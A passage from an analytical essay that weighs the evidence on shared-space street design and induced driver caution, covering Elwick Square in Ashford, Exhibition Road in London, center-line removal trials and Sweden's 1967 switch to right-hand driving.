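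An Irish evaluation in the same review covers 91 traffic-calming schemes in villages and small towns. The most successful ones combined a gateway at the entrance with built-out curbs and a central island, while signs and painted lines made no difference on their own. This suggests that removing signs and lines may do little by itself, and that most of the effect comes from changing the shape of the road. *Measure No.22* concluded that the claim that shared space reduces speeds "remains unproven". The review may not be fully independent, because the University of the West of England, where Melia taught, keeps it in its repository.

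Local Transport Note 1/11 also drew on the research to claim that all ten sites had 30 mph limits but average speeds of around 20 mph, which would suggest that design slows drivers even when the law doesn't require it. But Moody and Melia, like Ashford Borough Council, say Elwick Square has a 20 mph limit, so drivers there may simply have been obeying the law. On safety, the note said only that shared space and conventional streets had "a comparable number of casualties", although some schemes had attracted more pedestrians and cyclists. This is a much weaker claim than Monderman's. Moody and Melia objected that the note ignored two Dutch studies, cited in MVA's own 2009 review, which suggested that risk might rise where traffic was heavier.

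MVA's researchers saw no one negotiate by eye contact, which advocates had treated as central to how shared space works. Drivers slowed for people who looked as if they were about to cross, even if those people had not noticed the car. This is encouraging for blind pedestrians, since drivers may respond to them without eye contact. But it also means that much depends on drivers choosing to slow down. The note reported that they did so more readily when they had already slowed to about 15 mph, and some of the traffic at Elwick Square was moving faster than that.

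### Who yielded at Elwick Square

Moody filmed the square in early 2011. He divided the area into three zones: the middle, where pedestrians could fully share space with vehicles; the edges, where an ordinary street would have a footway; and the courtesy crossings. He did this before watching the footage, so he could not fit the zones to what he saw. He tracked 281 pedestrian movements and excluded those that stayed entirely within the edge zone, leaving 179 crossings.

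Pedestrians went around the edge of the square in 56 percent of the crossings. Most people used the courtesy crossings, which made their route longer, and those who entered the middle usually chose a short stretch with only one stream of traffic. Pedestrians ran in 17 percent of all crossings, or about 30, and in 24 percent of those in the middle zone.

When a pedestrian's path and a vehicle's path conflicted, the pedestrian was the first to be careful and give way 72 percent of the time. In 20 percent of conflicts, the driver then yielded too, and in 52 percent the pedestrian waited for the traffic to pass. The driver yielded at once in the remaining 28 percent. Drivers therefore let the pedestrian go first nearly half the time, which is more often than the 72 percent figure alone suggests.

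Drivers gave way first in only 37 percent of the conflicts at the courtesy crossings, although most pedestrians treated these like zebra crossings, where British drivers must give way. Courtesy crossings like these reassure people more than they protect them. The designers added the crossings even though shared space was supposed to remove this sort of cue.

Moody also stopped every fifth person passing through the square between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on three weekdays and interviewed 144 people. The comparison below between the square and the old road covers the 124 who answered that question.

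| Question | Yes | No | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you ever worried about sharing space here? | 72% | 23% | 5% don't know |
| Would you prefer ordinary footways and signal crossings? | 64% | 29% | 7% don't know |
| Is this a place where you can stop and socialize? | 33% | 65% | 2% don't know |
| Would you change the layout? | 74% | 24% | 2% don't know |
| Did you feel safer in the previous layout? | 80% | 14% | 6% the same |

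Allowing only for sampling error, the share who had felt safer before is between about 73 and 87 percent. People may misremember a road that had been gone for more than two years, and feeling safer beside it doesn't mean they were safer. A guardrail may calm someone standing next to 40 mph traffic, but they could still face a deadlier collision if they stepped past it. Monderman might even have counted the 80 percent as a success, as he did the complaints in Drachten.

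His theory depends on unease making drivers slower and more attentive, but the uneasy people here were pedestrians. Women were more often anxious than men, with 91 percent of women and 58 percent of men reporting anxiety about sharing the space. Similarly, 98 percent of women and 63 percent of men thought they had less priority than vehicles. Several parents worried about their children, and one would no longer let a son cross the square alone on the way to school. Daily users had not come to accept the design either, as 83 percent of them wanted changes, compared with 56 percent of people who came less than once a week. But daily users also had more to gain from a better layout.

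### The argument over the evidence

MVA had reached a very different result at the same place, recording that 100 percent of pedestrians followed their desire lines, the routes they would naturally take to their destinations. The department then advised designers in its guidance that sharing lets pedestrians "move more freely" and makes them more likely to keep to these lines.

That 100 percent came from 30 observations. If 30 randomly chosen people all follow the direct route, the true share who detour is unlikely to exceed about 10 percent, so chance cannot explain the gap between this result and Moody's 56 percent. The gap probably comes from the studies' different definitions. MVA's researchers drew five desire lines for each site after seeing where people walked. If most people go around the edge to avoid cars, a line drawn this way will go around the edge too, and everyone who follows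 it will appear to be moving freely. Moody and Melia suggested this explanation, and also that traffic might have been different on the day MVA filmed. Their own measure has a milder version of the problem, because some people who kept to the edge may have had a destination there.

The dispute became public in December 2011, when Local Transport Today's *Shared space guidance 'flawed' and Ashford scheme disliked, says study* (2011) reported Moody and Melia's criticisms to the transport profession. An opinion piece published alongside it, *The DfT's shared space guidance is based on flawed research* (Melia, 2011), also accused the Department for Transport of political spin. Two weeks later, Reid, who managed MVA's study, defended both the research and the guidance in *DfT's shared space guidance is objective and based on sound research* (2011). Melia then explained in *Shared space shouldn't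 be the default option for street design* (2012) that Moody had done the fieldwork in Ashford, while most of the criticism of MVA and the more political opinions were Melia's own, so the fieldwork can be judged separately from the charge of spin.

In MVA's defense, its research had already identified the conditions that caused trouble in Ashford. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *DfT Shared space project*, a summary of MVA's first report, says the full benefits are likely when vehicle flows are relatively low, speeds are well controlled and the space encourages pedestrian activity. MVA's interviews also found more negative attitudes at Elwick Square than at its other sites, possibly because of the traffic and because the square was too wide to cross quickly. Across the ten sites, drivers gave way more often where there were more pedestrians, fewer vehicles and fewer demarcations. Both sides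 therefore agreed that traffic volume and speed matter a great deal. Moody and Melia have the stronger argument about how the department used the evidence, because it based general advice about how people behave on associations and 30 observations.

Hamilton-Baillie defended the design differently. In Local Transport Today's *Ashford isn't perfect, concedes scheme adviser* (2012), he accepted that the square had not performed quite as expected, but said "I don't regret the principles". He called the square half-finished because nobody had built on the south side, which kept the number of pedestrians down. MVA's finding about pedestrian numbers makes this plausible. But numbers can also stay low if people avoid a square because drivers don't yield, and drivers don't yield because there are so few pedestrians. New shops might break this cycle, as might formal crossings, which interviewees suggested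 most often.

Moody and Melia acknowledged that it is hard to generalize from a single site. They also had no film of the old road, did not measure vehicle speeds and did not interview drivers. Without a comparison, the 72 percent is hard to interpret. On an ordinary street, a pedestrian away from a crossing usually waits for a gap, so a square where drivers yield first in 28 percent of conflicts may be an improvement. It is probably worse than a signal crossing, where the driver has to stop. Elwick Square replaced a layout that had signals, so people who had used them lost a right to cross and had to rely on drivers' courtesy.

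A study in Hereford shows how much the setting can matter. Hammond and Musselwhite, in *The attitudes, perceptions and concerns of pedestrians and vulnerable road users*, deliberately chose a street unlike Elwick Square. Widemarsh Street, which Hamilton-Baillie helped design, has low curbs, 14,000 to 21,000 pedestrians a day, and restrictions on vehicles from 10 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. The researchers collected 100 questionnaires and walked the street with small groups of older, mobility-impaired and blind or partially sighted people. Participants were very positive about the street, especially its appearance, but worried about the curbs and about vehicles entering it.

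Hammond and Musselwhite describe traffic on the Hereford street as light but also report a flow of about 122,000 vehicles a week, which would be more than Elwick Square carries. One of these must be wrong or refer to a wider area, so the large number of pedestrians is the more reliable difference between the two places. The Hereford street also kept a curb, and pedestrians had it nearly to themselves for much of the day. Its popularity is weak evidence of whether people would like a busy square without a curb or long periods with little traffic.

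### Whose caution lowers the count

The designers of Elwick Square wanted drivers to feel uncertain, and drivers may well have felt that way, which would be consistent with their lower speeds. But pedestrians also changed their behavior by taking longer routes, waiting and running, and they were the first to hold back in 72 percent of conflicts. Hammond and Musselwhite suggest that this is because drivers, enclosed in their vehicles, tend to underestimate the risk they impose on others, while pedestrians bear most of that risk. Pedestrians therefore have a much stronger reason to stop when it is unclear who goes first.

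In the simple model of harm used earlier, the care factor combines the driver's care and the pedestrian's. Either can prevent a collision by holding back, and we cannot tell from an accident count which one did. The effects are very different, however. When drivers slow down, they lose a few seconds and everyone nearby is safer, including people who cannot respond to traffic themselves. When pedestrians hold back instead, they lose time and freedom of movement, and anyone unable to judge the traffic gets little benefit.

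A few interviewees in Ashford knew people who avoided the square altogether, and one had avoided it for a long time before getting used to it. Moody and Melia could not say how common this was because they interviewed only people who were there. For the same reason, their survey probably understates how uneasy the town's residents felt. The four casualties recorded by January 2011 are therefore consistent with the square having become safer to cross, nervous people having stopped crossing it, or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require counts of pedestrians by age, sex and disability, and records of how long they waited and who yielded, from both before and after the work. Ashford has data only on who yielded, and only from after the ring road was removed.

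## Kensington High Street and Exhibition Road in London

The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea rebuilt two busy London streets. It finished work on Kensington High Street in 2003, having removed guardrails and surplus signs but kept the traffic signals and most of the curbs. It finished Exhibition Road, home to three of London's best-known museums, in 2011 and removed the curbs there too. The main evidence is casualty counts for the High Street and video of drivers and pedestrians for Exhibition Road.

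### Casualties on Kensington High Street

According to *From Vision to Reality 4.3*, a case study in a street-design guide, workers removed guardrails, bollards, traffic islands and staggered crossings from the High Street and moved signals and signs onto lampposts. At a staggered crossing, pedestrians cross half the road, walk along an island and then cross the other half. The plan met significant opposition, and the first safety audit raised the loss of the guardrails as a concern.

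The council finished the work in September 2003. Streetsblog's *Accidents Halved As Street is Stripped of ‘Safety’ Features* (2007) quoted a newspaper report that accidents had fallen 44 percent, from 71 a year to 40. The council put the fall on comparable London roads at 17.5 percent. Streetsblog also reported that the number of pedestrians hurt fell from 26 a year to nine.

If accidents on the High Street had fallen only as much as on comparable roads, there would have been about 59 a year, so 40 is about a third fewer than expected. *Removing "safety features" reduced accidents* (2007) gives a fall in casualties of 47 percent on the street and 35 percent across the borough, which means the street had only about 18 percent fewer casualties than expected. If 71 and 40 are counts from single years, the true fall in accidents could be from 17 to 62 percent, and the street may have done no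 better than comparable roads. The fall in pedestrian injuries is harder to dismiss, with a range of 26 to 84 percent. Averages over several years would narrow both ranges.

These counts are not adjusted for changes in traffic on the street. They overstate the improvement if some drivers switched to other routes, and understate it if the street attracted more pedestrians. Regression to the mean is less of a concern than in Christiansfeld, because the council rebuilt the High Street partly to improve its image.

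Evidence from elsewhere in London is mixed on whether removing guardrails explains the improvement. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's main roads, commissioned a review of 70 junctions and crossings where guardrails had been removed. Auto Express' *Removing safety railings cuts pedestrian deaths* reports that 56 percent fewer pedestrians were killed or seriously injured, and that the researchers thought this was likely due to a change in drivers' attitudes, much as Monderman would have. At one type of staggered crossing, TfL recorded a fall in fatal or serious pedestrian collisions from 17 to four.

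An earlier, much larger comparison found no such improvement. After TfL removed guardrails at 808 sites, collisions rose from 1,913 to 2,015, according to TransportXtra's *Accidents up where guardrail cut*, and pedestrian casualties rose from 416 to 463, according to its *TfL releases pedestrian guardrail data*. TfL considered this broadly in line with London trends. Removing guardrails may make collisions less severe, since the 70-site figures cover only deaths and serious injuries, but the larger comparison makes a big fall in the number of collisions unlikely. On the High Street, the simpler crossings may have helped as much as the removal of guardrails.

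### A ridged strip in place of the curb

Forster (2009) reported in *Shared surface plan for Exhibition Road axed in favour of ‘safe space’* that the council dropped its original plan for a fully shared surface after a critical safety audit and pressure from disability campaigners. The new plan kept the level surface but divided it into zones with a delineator, an 800-millimeter strip of ridged "corduroy" paving that people can feel underfoot.

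A later audit cleared the design, but the charity Guide Dogs disputed the use of corduroy paving and went to court. *Charity Takes Legal Action Against The Royal Borough Of Kensington And Chelsea*, a statement from its lawyers, Irwin Mitchell, called the plans unlawful and dangerous. In March 2010 the charity won permission for a judicial review, according to TransportXtra's *Judicial Review for Exhibition Road* (2010). The two sides then put the case on hold and agreed to test the paving further, as they announced in *Guide Dogs and the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea join forces*. The council went ahead with the strip. Laboratory tests can show whether people reliably detect a delineator, but a strip that everybody can feel still does not deflect a wheel as a curb does.

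The council changed much more than the surface. Kaparias and Wang report that it narrowed the roadway from 16 meters to eight, moved it to the eastern side, and gave most of the freed space to pedestrians. It banned several turns and closed Thurloe Street, at the southern end, to through traffic. At the junction with Cromwell Road, a wide straight crossing replaced one of two staggered ones. On one approach to that junction, Kaparias and Wang counted 744 vehicles in an evening hour before the work and 144 after it.

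### Counting conflicts instead of crashes

A single street usually has too few crashes for researchers to learn much from them within a few years, as the Drachten counts showed. Researchers therefore also study conflicts, which are near misses where somebody has to act to avoid a collision. For *Analysis of pedestrian-vehicle traffic conflicts in street designs*, Kaparias, Bell and colleagues (2013) filmed five locations on and around Exhibition Road for five hours each in August 2008, and again between October and December 2011.

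To identify a conflict, an observer projects the paths of a pedestrian and a vehicle from their speeds and directions. The observer counts a conflict only if the two would have collided, one of them had to brake, speed up or turn to prevent it, and this happened where vehicles normally drive. Stops that drivers make out of courtesy don't count, nor do pauses that pedestrians make to look before crossing.

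Four measurements determine how serious the conflict was:

- the time left before the collision, which is the vehicle's distance from the collision point divided by its speed
- how sharply the person braked, accelerated or changed pace
- whether they changed speed, direction or both
- how far apart they were, in vehicle lengths

A chart converts these into a grade, where Grade 1 is slight and Grades 2 to 4 are serious. For example, a car traveling at 25 km/h, eight meters from a pedestrian's path, would arrive in about 1.2 seconds. If the driver could just stop in time by braking at about 3.0 m/s², the conflict would be Grade 2. In the researchers' example of Grade 4, a pedestrian breaks from a walk into a sprint to avoid a van.

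| Location | Main change | Conflicts | Serious conflicts | Conflicts per 1,000 pedestrians crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition Road, north | Level surface | 5 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 10.2 → 18.8 |
| Exhibition Road, middle | Level surface | 7 → 12 | 0 → 2 | 12.1 → 11.7 |
| Cromwell Road, east | Staggered crossing kept | 17 → 27 | 5 → 12 | 4.1 → 6.9 |
| Cromwell Road, west | Straight crossing | 43 → 41 | 7 → 13 | 9.7 → 7.0 |
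| Thurloe Street | No through traffic | 56 → 12 | 13 → 0 | 13.9 → 1.5 |
| All five | | 128 → 104 | 25 → 28 | 9.4 → 5.3 |

The overall rate fell by 43 percent, but the whole improvement came from Thurloe Street. At the other four locations combined, conflicts rose from 72 to 92, and the rate rose from about 7.5 to 8.0 per 1,000 pedestrians. Serious conflicts at those four locations increased from 12 to 28. After adjusting for the larger number of pedestrians, a change this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. Some of Thurloe Street's conflicts may also have moved to Thurloe Place, which now carries its southbound traffic and was not among the five locations.

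Conflicts on the level surface doubled from 12 to 24, even though traffic roughly halved. Kaparias and colleagues attributed the increase largely to the greater number of pedestrians. But if opportunities for conflict are proportional to the number of pedestrians multiplied by the number of vehicles, conflicts should have fallen by about a fifth. The counts are small, though, and the researchers filmed within a month of completion, while people were still getting used to the layout. They also wanted other observers to repeat the analysis, since deciding whether somebody had to act involves judgment.

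Conflicts predict crashes only if the two rise and fall together, and a new street design could change that relationship. At these five locations, slight conflicts fell by a quarter but serious ones did not fall, so a total made up mostly of slight conflicts could be misleading. Conflict counts, like accident counts, also miss people who wait until the road is clear or stay away, as some did at Elwick Square.

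### Slower cars and waiting pedestrians

*Behavioural analysis of interactions between pedestrians and vehicles in street designs* (Kaparias, Bell and colleagues, 2015) used the same footage to study who gave way. On the main stretch of Exhibition Road, there were 241 encounters between pedestrians and a steadily moving car before the redesign and 196 after it. Pedestrians stopped to let the car pass in 32 percent of encounters before the redesign and 56 percent after, while drivers slowed or stopped in 14 percent before and 7 percent after. Uncertainty about priority is supposed to make drivers more likely to give way. The researchers suggested that in lighter traffic, pedestrians may prefer to wait a few seconds for a single car.

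The results were more favorable for encounters with cars that were stationary or moving slower than walking pace. These encounters increased from 8 before the redesign to 75 after it, and pedestrians kept their pace in 73 of the 75. When encounters with faster cars are included, pedestrians kept their pace a little under half the time both before and after the redesign.

The published speeds conflict. In the 2015 study, cars in these encounters averaged 16.7 km/h before the work and 16.1 km/h after it. Kaparias, Hirani and colleagues (2016) reported a fall from 40.5 to 29.0 km/h on the same stretch, using the same footage and the same definition of an encounter. Kaparias, Ainemukama and Batista (2025), in *The impact of integrated street design on flow-density curves*, timed vehicles over a fixed distance and estimated that speeds in free-flowing traffic fell from 40 to 26 km/h, so the larger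 fall is more likely to be right. But a narrower roadway, rather than uncertainty, may have slowed the drivers, as at Elwick Square.

Pedestrians became less cautious in one respect, accepting shorter gaps in traffic. The 2016 study estimated that the critical gap, which pedestrians accept as often as they reject, fell from 5.2 to 4.45 seconds, while the average crossing time rose from 5.1 to 5.7 seconds. The researchers saw this as a sign of comfort and confidence, but risk compensation also predicts it when cars slow down. Before the redesign, the critical gap was about as long as the crossing. Afterward it was more than a second shorter, so pedestrians depended more on clearing the car's path before they finished crossing or on the driver slowing down. These results are based on only 77 accepted gaps.

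The same study concluded that vulnerable pedestrians, such as older people, benefited most, partly because older people at the Cromwell Road junction were no longer significantly less likely to accept a gap. This argument is weak because the estimated difference between them and other pedestrians there hardly changed. On the level surface, older people's odds of accepting a gap fell from about half those of other pedestrians to about a quarter. The samples are too small to show that older people became more hesitant, but they don't show a benefit either. None of these studies analyzed blind pedestrians separately.

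The redesign may also have affected behavior at the eastern Cromwell Road crossing, which the council had not yet substantially changed. Kaparias and Tsonev (2023), in *Pedestrian behaviour in integrated street designs*, recorded 1,081 pedestrians at four locations. At this crossing, a considerably higher proportion crossed on red or outside the marked area after the work. They suggested that the wider redesign encouraged people to cross more freely, which could be risky where the old layout remained. Serious conflicts at the crossing rose from five to 12. Traffic at the junction had hardly slowed, so any confidence people gained on Exhibition Road was misplaced there.

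### Clutter, curbs and traffic

Kensington High Street provides modest support for removing street clutter while keeping protection for pedestrians. Its signals still stopped cars, so pedestrians could cross without relying on drivers' courtesy, and casualties fell more than on comparable roads. The before-and-after figures can't show whether casualties fell because drivers felt less sure of themselves or because the crossings were more direct.

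Exhibition Road is a poor test of removing protection, because the council removed the curbs but also protected pedestrians by reducing traffic, lowering speeds and shortening the distance to cross. The clearest gains were on Thurloe Street, where most of the cars disappeared. The 2025 study found that pedestrians there slowed from 2.1 to 1.3 meters per second, while walking speeds on Exhibition Road hardly changed. The researchers attributed the difference to the vehicles that remained on Exhibition Road. A fairer test would narrow two similar roads and cut their traffic equally, but remove the curbs from only one. Without such a test, lower speeds on Exhibition Road do not justify removing curbs elsewhere.

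The council later had doubts about the design. In April 2019 it consulted on measures to "protect pedestrians" and "improve crossing visibility", according to the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB). TransportXtra's *Safety changes for Exhibition Road* (2019) reported the next month that the council had shown a local access group a full-scale model of one measure, though a spokesman refused to say what it was. RNIB's *Response to decision to reverse shared space scheme on Exhibition Road* treated the changes as a reversal of the whole scheme, but it is unclear how much the council rebuilt.

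Motor vehicles still use at least part of the road. In July 2026 the council announced a temporary order to keep them out during crane works (*Exhibition Road*, 2026). Its officers consider it standard practice to judge road safety by comparing casualty data from the three years before and after a change. That comparison would be hard to interpret for anything built around 2019, because the later years would include the pandemic and a borough-wide 20 mph limit that Kensington and Chelsea council completed by March 2021.

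## Whether caution lasts: center lines, traffic lights and Sweden's 1967 switch

Exhibition Road changed in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of uncertainty. Other changes altered less of the street. Engineers have left the center line off newly surfaced roads and switched off traffic signals at junctions, and in 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. These cases can also show how long induced caution lasts, if someone kept measuring as people got used to the change.

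### Roads without a center line

A center line may reassure drivers that nobody will cross onto their side of the road, and some drivers keep close to it whatever the traffic. In a trial, TfL left the central markings off parts of three main roads with 30 mph (48 km/h) limits after resurfacing. *Centre line removal trial* (Cooper and Wright, 2014) reports average speeds before and after, measured off-peak in dry weather. Small mismatches in the table come from rounding.

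| Road and length of trial | Direction | Before (mph) | After (mph) | Measured change | Adjusted for new surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Sisters Road, 650 m | North | 31.4 | 29.0 | −2.5 | −7.0 |
| | South | 32.4 | 28.3 | −4.1 | −8.6 |
| Wickham Road, 300 m | East | 34.2 | 31.3 | −2.9 | −7.4 |
| | West | 31.3 | 28.3 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| Brighton Road, 600 m | North | 30.0 | 28.9 | −1.1 | −5.6 |
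| | South | 29.2 | 28.3 | −0.9 | −5.4 |

All the measured changes were statistically significant at the 95 percent level except the southbound one on Brighton Road. The adjustment comes from another section of Wickham Road, where TfL put the markings back after resurfacing and average speeds rose by 4.5 mph, presumably because drivers go faster on a smooth surface. Cooper and Wright therefore added 4.5 mph to the measured fall in speed at every site.

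That one section of road accounts for nearly two-thirds of the average adjusted fall in speed of 6.9 mph. If the other roads were smoother to begin with, resurfacing would have sped drivers up less there, and the adjustment is too large. The measured falls average 2.4 mph, which is the more cautious estimate.

TfL also widened the cycle lanes on Wickham Road and Brighton Road by 40 centimeters, which can slow drivers by itself. Wilde's article in the ILO Encyclopaedia, *Accident Models* (2011), cites studies in which speeds changed by 1.7 km/h (Ontario) or 3.2 km/h (New South Wales) for every 30 centimeters of lane width. At those rates, the wider cycle lanes would cut speeds by 1.4 to 2.7 mph. Even the lower figure is about half the fall measured on Wickham Road and more than the whole fall on Brighton Road, although leaving off the central hatching gave drivers some width back. Seven Sisters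 Road is the better test because TfL widened no cycle lanes there, and speeds still fell by an average of 3.3 mph.

The follow-up was short. TfL's pre-trial collision records run to November 2013 at two sites and March 2014 at the third, and its report came out in August 2014. If the resurfacing began when those records ended, drivers had at most nine months to get used to the missing line. The report gives only one set of speeds from after the resurfacing, so it can't show whether the effect was shrinking.

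TfL planned to review collisions once it had three years of data, but even that might not have been enough to show whether the trial reduced them. Cooper and Wright cite a British estimate that each 1 mph cut in average speed reduces accidents by about 5 percent. At that rate, the measured falls in speed would mean about 12 percent fewer accidents, and the adjusted falls about 30 percent fewer. The three sites had 63 collisions in the three years before the trial. A 12 percent cut would leave about 55, and a drop that small could easily happen by chance.

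TfL was following an earlier example. According to BBC News' *Are roads safer with no central white lines?* (2016), Wiltshire County Council stopped repainting some center lines between 1997 and 2002, and concluded that this improved safety on roads with limits of 30 mph or less. The motoring website PistonHeads reported the council's claim that casualties fell by 35 percent at 12 sites. A trade association of road-marking contractors called the data statistically weak and accused the council of ignoring a site that had gone three years without an accident until the line disappeared.

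The contractors' complaint was reasonable, though they had an obvious interest in painted lines. If the periods before and after were equally long, a 35 percent fall would stand out from chance only if there had been more than about 50 casualties in the first period. Wiltshire has since increased its spending on road markings, giving priority to fast rural roads (Salisbury Radio, *Increased investment in white line painting improves highways*, 2026). This is consistent with the council's earlier claim of a benefit, which covered only slower roads.

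The main contrary result comes from East Lothian in southeast Scotland, where researchers from the University of the West of England compared five roads that lost their center lines with four that kept their existing layout. East Lothian Council said earlier studies had generally found significant falls in speed, and it expected the 18-month project to quantify them. Instead, *East Lothian Centre Line Removal Trial* (Road Safety Knowledge Centre, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference between the two groups at 20 or 30 mph limits, in peak or off-peak periods.

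The trial compared only four roads with two others at the 20 mph limit, and one road with two others at the 30 mph limit, so it could easily have missed a fall of 1 or 2 mph. It would have been much less likely to miss a fall of 7 mph, which is another reason to distrust TfL's adjusted figures. By then the idea had already entered official guidance in neighboring Edinburgh. City of Edinburgh Council's *Omitting Centrelines* (2017) illustrated its advice with pictures from TfL's trial, which had shown only that speeds fell over a few months.

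A Finnish experiment that Wilde describes gives stronger evidence that visual cues affect speed, although it added a cue rather than removing one. Researchers put reflector posts along 548 kilometers of randomly selected highway sections and compared them with 586 kilometers without posts. After dark, drivers went faster where there were posts, and the accident rate did not fall and may have risen. Because the sections were selected at random, the roads with posts were probably not faster to begin with. But the posts also helped drivers see where the road went, so they may have sped up because they could actually see better.

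### Junctions without signals

Switching off traffic signals doesn't change a junction's layout, but it removes protection as well as reassurance. Bristol City Council tried it at two sites in March 2010. Moody and Melia summarize Firth's (2011) study of pedestrians there, who had to cross traffic of around 600 vehicles an hour in both directions combined. Attitudes varied between the sites, but most pedestrians believed signals were safer and easier to use.

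At that flow, a vehicle passes every six seconds on average. If vehicles arrive at random and never give way, a pedestrian who needs a five-second gap will wait about three seconds, while one who needs ten seconds will wait about 16. An agile person might therefore cross sooner without signals, but someone who walks half as fast would wait more than five times as long. Signals also spare both people from judging gaps. The Bristol study provides no crash data, and opinions about signals can't show whether drivers became more careful or stayed that way.

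The closest crash evidence on removing signals comes from places where engineers added them. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, cites an American study by Short, Woelfl and Chang, who found that new signals changed the types of crashes but not the total. If the same holds in reverse, removing signals should leave the total about the same, as roughly happened at De Drift in Drachten over eight years. The improvement in Christiansfeld may not be due to removing the signals, because engineers rebuilt the junction at the same time. This evidence doesn't show that switching off signals alone makes a junction safer.

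Israeli engineers made the green light blink for its last two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow was coming. Evans reports that crashes increased. A later study using film found that the blinking put drivers under pressure to decide. Evans explains that some decided early to go through and then changed their minds, causing rear-end crashes. This only partly supports Monderman's suspicion of extra cues, because the blinking light hurried drivers, whereas he worried about signs that made them complacent.

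### Sweden changes sides

Sweden switched to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday, September 3, 1967. The country had about 2 million motor vehicles, and planners expected old habits to cause trouble. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by Baldwin, an American highway official who was there, covers the first two months. Fatal accidents were well below average for the time of year, while total accidents were about average. Injury accidents involving bicycles and mopeds were above average in the first few weeks.

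The yearly figures also show a drop. The Local's *No new record-low for road deaths in Sweden* (2017) gives 1,313 deaths in each of the worst years, 1965 and 1966. Popular Science gives 1,077 for 1967, 18 percent fewer than in 1965, and says the total gradually rose again afterward, although deaths per 100,000 cars kept falling.

Only four months of 1967 came after the switch. If people had died at the 1965 rate before the switch, about 880 would have died by September, leaving fewer than 200 deaths for the rest of the year, compared with more than 400 at the old rate. So either deaths more than halved after the switch, or they had started to fall before it. An earlier fall is plausible, because from January 1967 the law required pedestrians to obey signals and use nearby crossings.

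Accounts of the switch often add that motor insurance claims fell by 40 percent, then returned to normal within six weeks. The figure is poorly documented but compatible with Baldwin's report. If the fall shrank steadily to nothing over six weeks, claims over two months would average only about 14 percent below normal, which an observer might well call "about average".

Wilde cited Sweden's switch, among others, as evidence for risk homeostasis. In his account, serious accidents returned to their earlier trend once drivers learned that they had overestimated the danger. In a 1987 talk covered in Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987), Adams called the effect a "national false sense of insecurity", which explains both the improvement and its disappearance. Officials expected the switch to increase deaths, but people responded so strongly that deaths fell at first, which put the risk-compensation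 fraction used earlier, 1 − A/E, above 1.

But the government had also reduced speed limits. Baldwin records that it cut the urban limit from 50 to 40 km/h and set temporary limits of 90 km/h on freeways and, after two days at 60, 70 km/h on other roads. By the end of October it had raised the freeway limit to 100 and the general rural limit to 80, and let local authorities raise the urban limit. If urban drivers had slowed by the full 10 km/h, accidents would have fallen by about a quarter under the British rule of 5 percent per mph, whether or not drivers felt uneasy. The government then raised the limits just when caution should have been wearing off under Wilde's theory.

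Publicity and supervision could have had a similar effect. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crosswalks in the early days to remind people of the change. The authorities also announced they would apply the new rule on yielding to traffic from the right much more strictly than the old one. Less driving is a weaker explanation, because Baldwin found traffic fell only very slightly.

People did make mistakes. A survey for the commission in charge of the switch found that the average driver lapsed into driving on the left at least once. A report in late October found that about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before the change. Deaths fell even though people made these mistakes and the number of accidents was normal, which suggests that lower speeds made collisions less severe. Drivers might have slowed down because they were uneasy or because the speed limits were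 lower.

Roesel (2017) offers a different explanation, which would make part of the improvement permanent. Almost all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so before the switch drivers sat beside the curb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. After the switch they sat near the middle of the road. Roesel compared Sweden with other European countries whose accident figures matched Sweden's after 1967, when they all drove on the right. From the differences before 1967, he estimated that driving on the right cut Swedish road risk by about 30 percent.

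This conflicts with Wilde's claim that serious accidents returned to their earlier trend. Wilde compared Sweden with its own past, while Roesel compared it with other countries. Roesel's method accounts for changes that affected the whole of Europe, but its estimate may include the effects of other lasting improvements that Sweden made around 1967. The fall in deaths per car doesn't show which of them is right, because accident rates per kilometer driven fell throughout the century, as Wilde noted.

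Iceland made the same switch on May 26, 1968. Evans reports a substantial drop in deaths there too, and Wilde says serious accidents later returned to trend. The same pattern in a second country makes coincidence less likely. But Iceland had only about 40,000 drivers, so few people died each year and the number could change a lot by chance.

Sweden's drop in deaths was real, but at least partly temporary if Wilde is right about the trend. Induced caution probably contributed, since planners had expected deaths to rise and many people were nervous while the early speed limits were in force. It is impossible to say how much, because the government relaxed the limits and withdrew the volunteers while drivers were getting used to the new side of the road.

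### When people learn that a road is safe

Sweden and Iceland are the only cases here that researchers followed long enough to see this kind of effect fade. The improvement at the Laweiplein lasted, but that junction is a roundabout, and its curve slows drivers however well they know it.

Wilde cites an American study of narrowed lanes in which drivers who didn't know the road slowed by 6.7 km/h and those who did slowed by 4.6 km/h. Familiarity may therefore remove about a third of the response. These figures may overstate how much caution lasts when only a cue has changed, however, because a narrower lane still leaves less room for error after drivers get used to it.

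Caution based on an exaggerated fear should fade fastest, because every uneventful trip is evidence against the fear. A Swedish commuter who expected chaos in September 1967 had made dozens of uneventful trips by the end of October. Drivers at an unmarked junction learn the same way, as do software users who come to click through a familiar warning.

Overconfidence is harder to unlearn. Evans describes a study by Herms (1972), who compared 400 painted crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but after adjusting for that, the risk there was still about twice as high. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safer than drivers' behavior justified. The painted crosswalks may also have been in more dangerous places. But if Evans is right, people had little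 chance to discover their mistake, because a pedestrian was hit at each painted crosswalk only about once every 11 years on average.

Caution can also last when drivers keep meeting whatever prompts it. Evans notes that the risk of death and serious injury falls on slippery roads, even though crashes may become more frequent, and suggests that drivers take more care. Ice stays slippery however experienced the driver is. On the London roads, Cooper and Wright thought that drivers slowed most when they met oncoming vehicles, though they could not confirm this from their data. At the average flow on Seven Sisters Road, a driver would meet roughly a dozen vehicles along the 650 meters without a line, and knowing the road would not remove the uncertainty about the next one. On a quiet street with few oncoming vehicles, the missing line might make little difference, which could help explain the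 East Lothian result.

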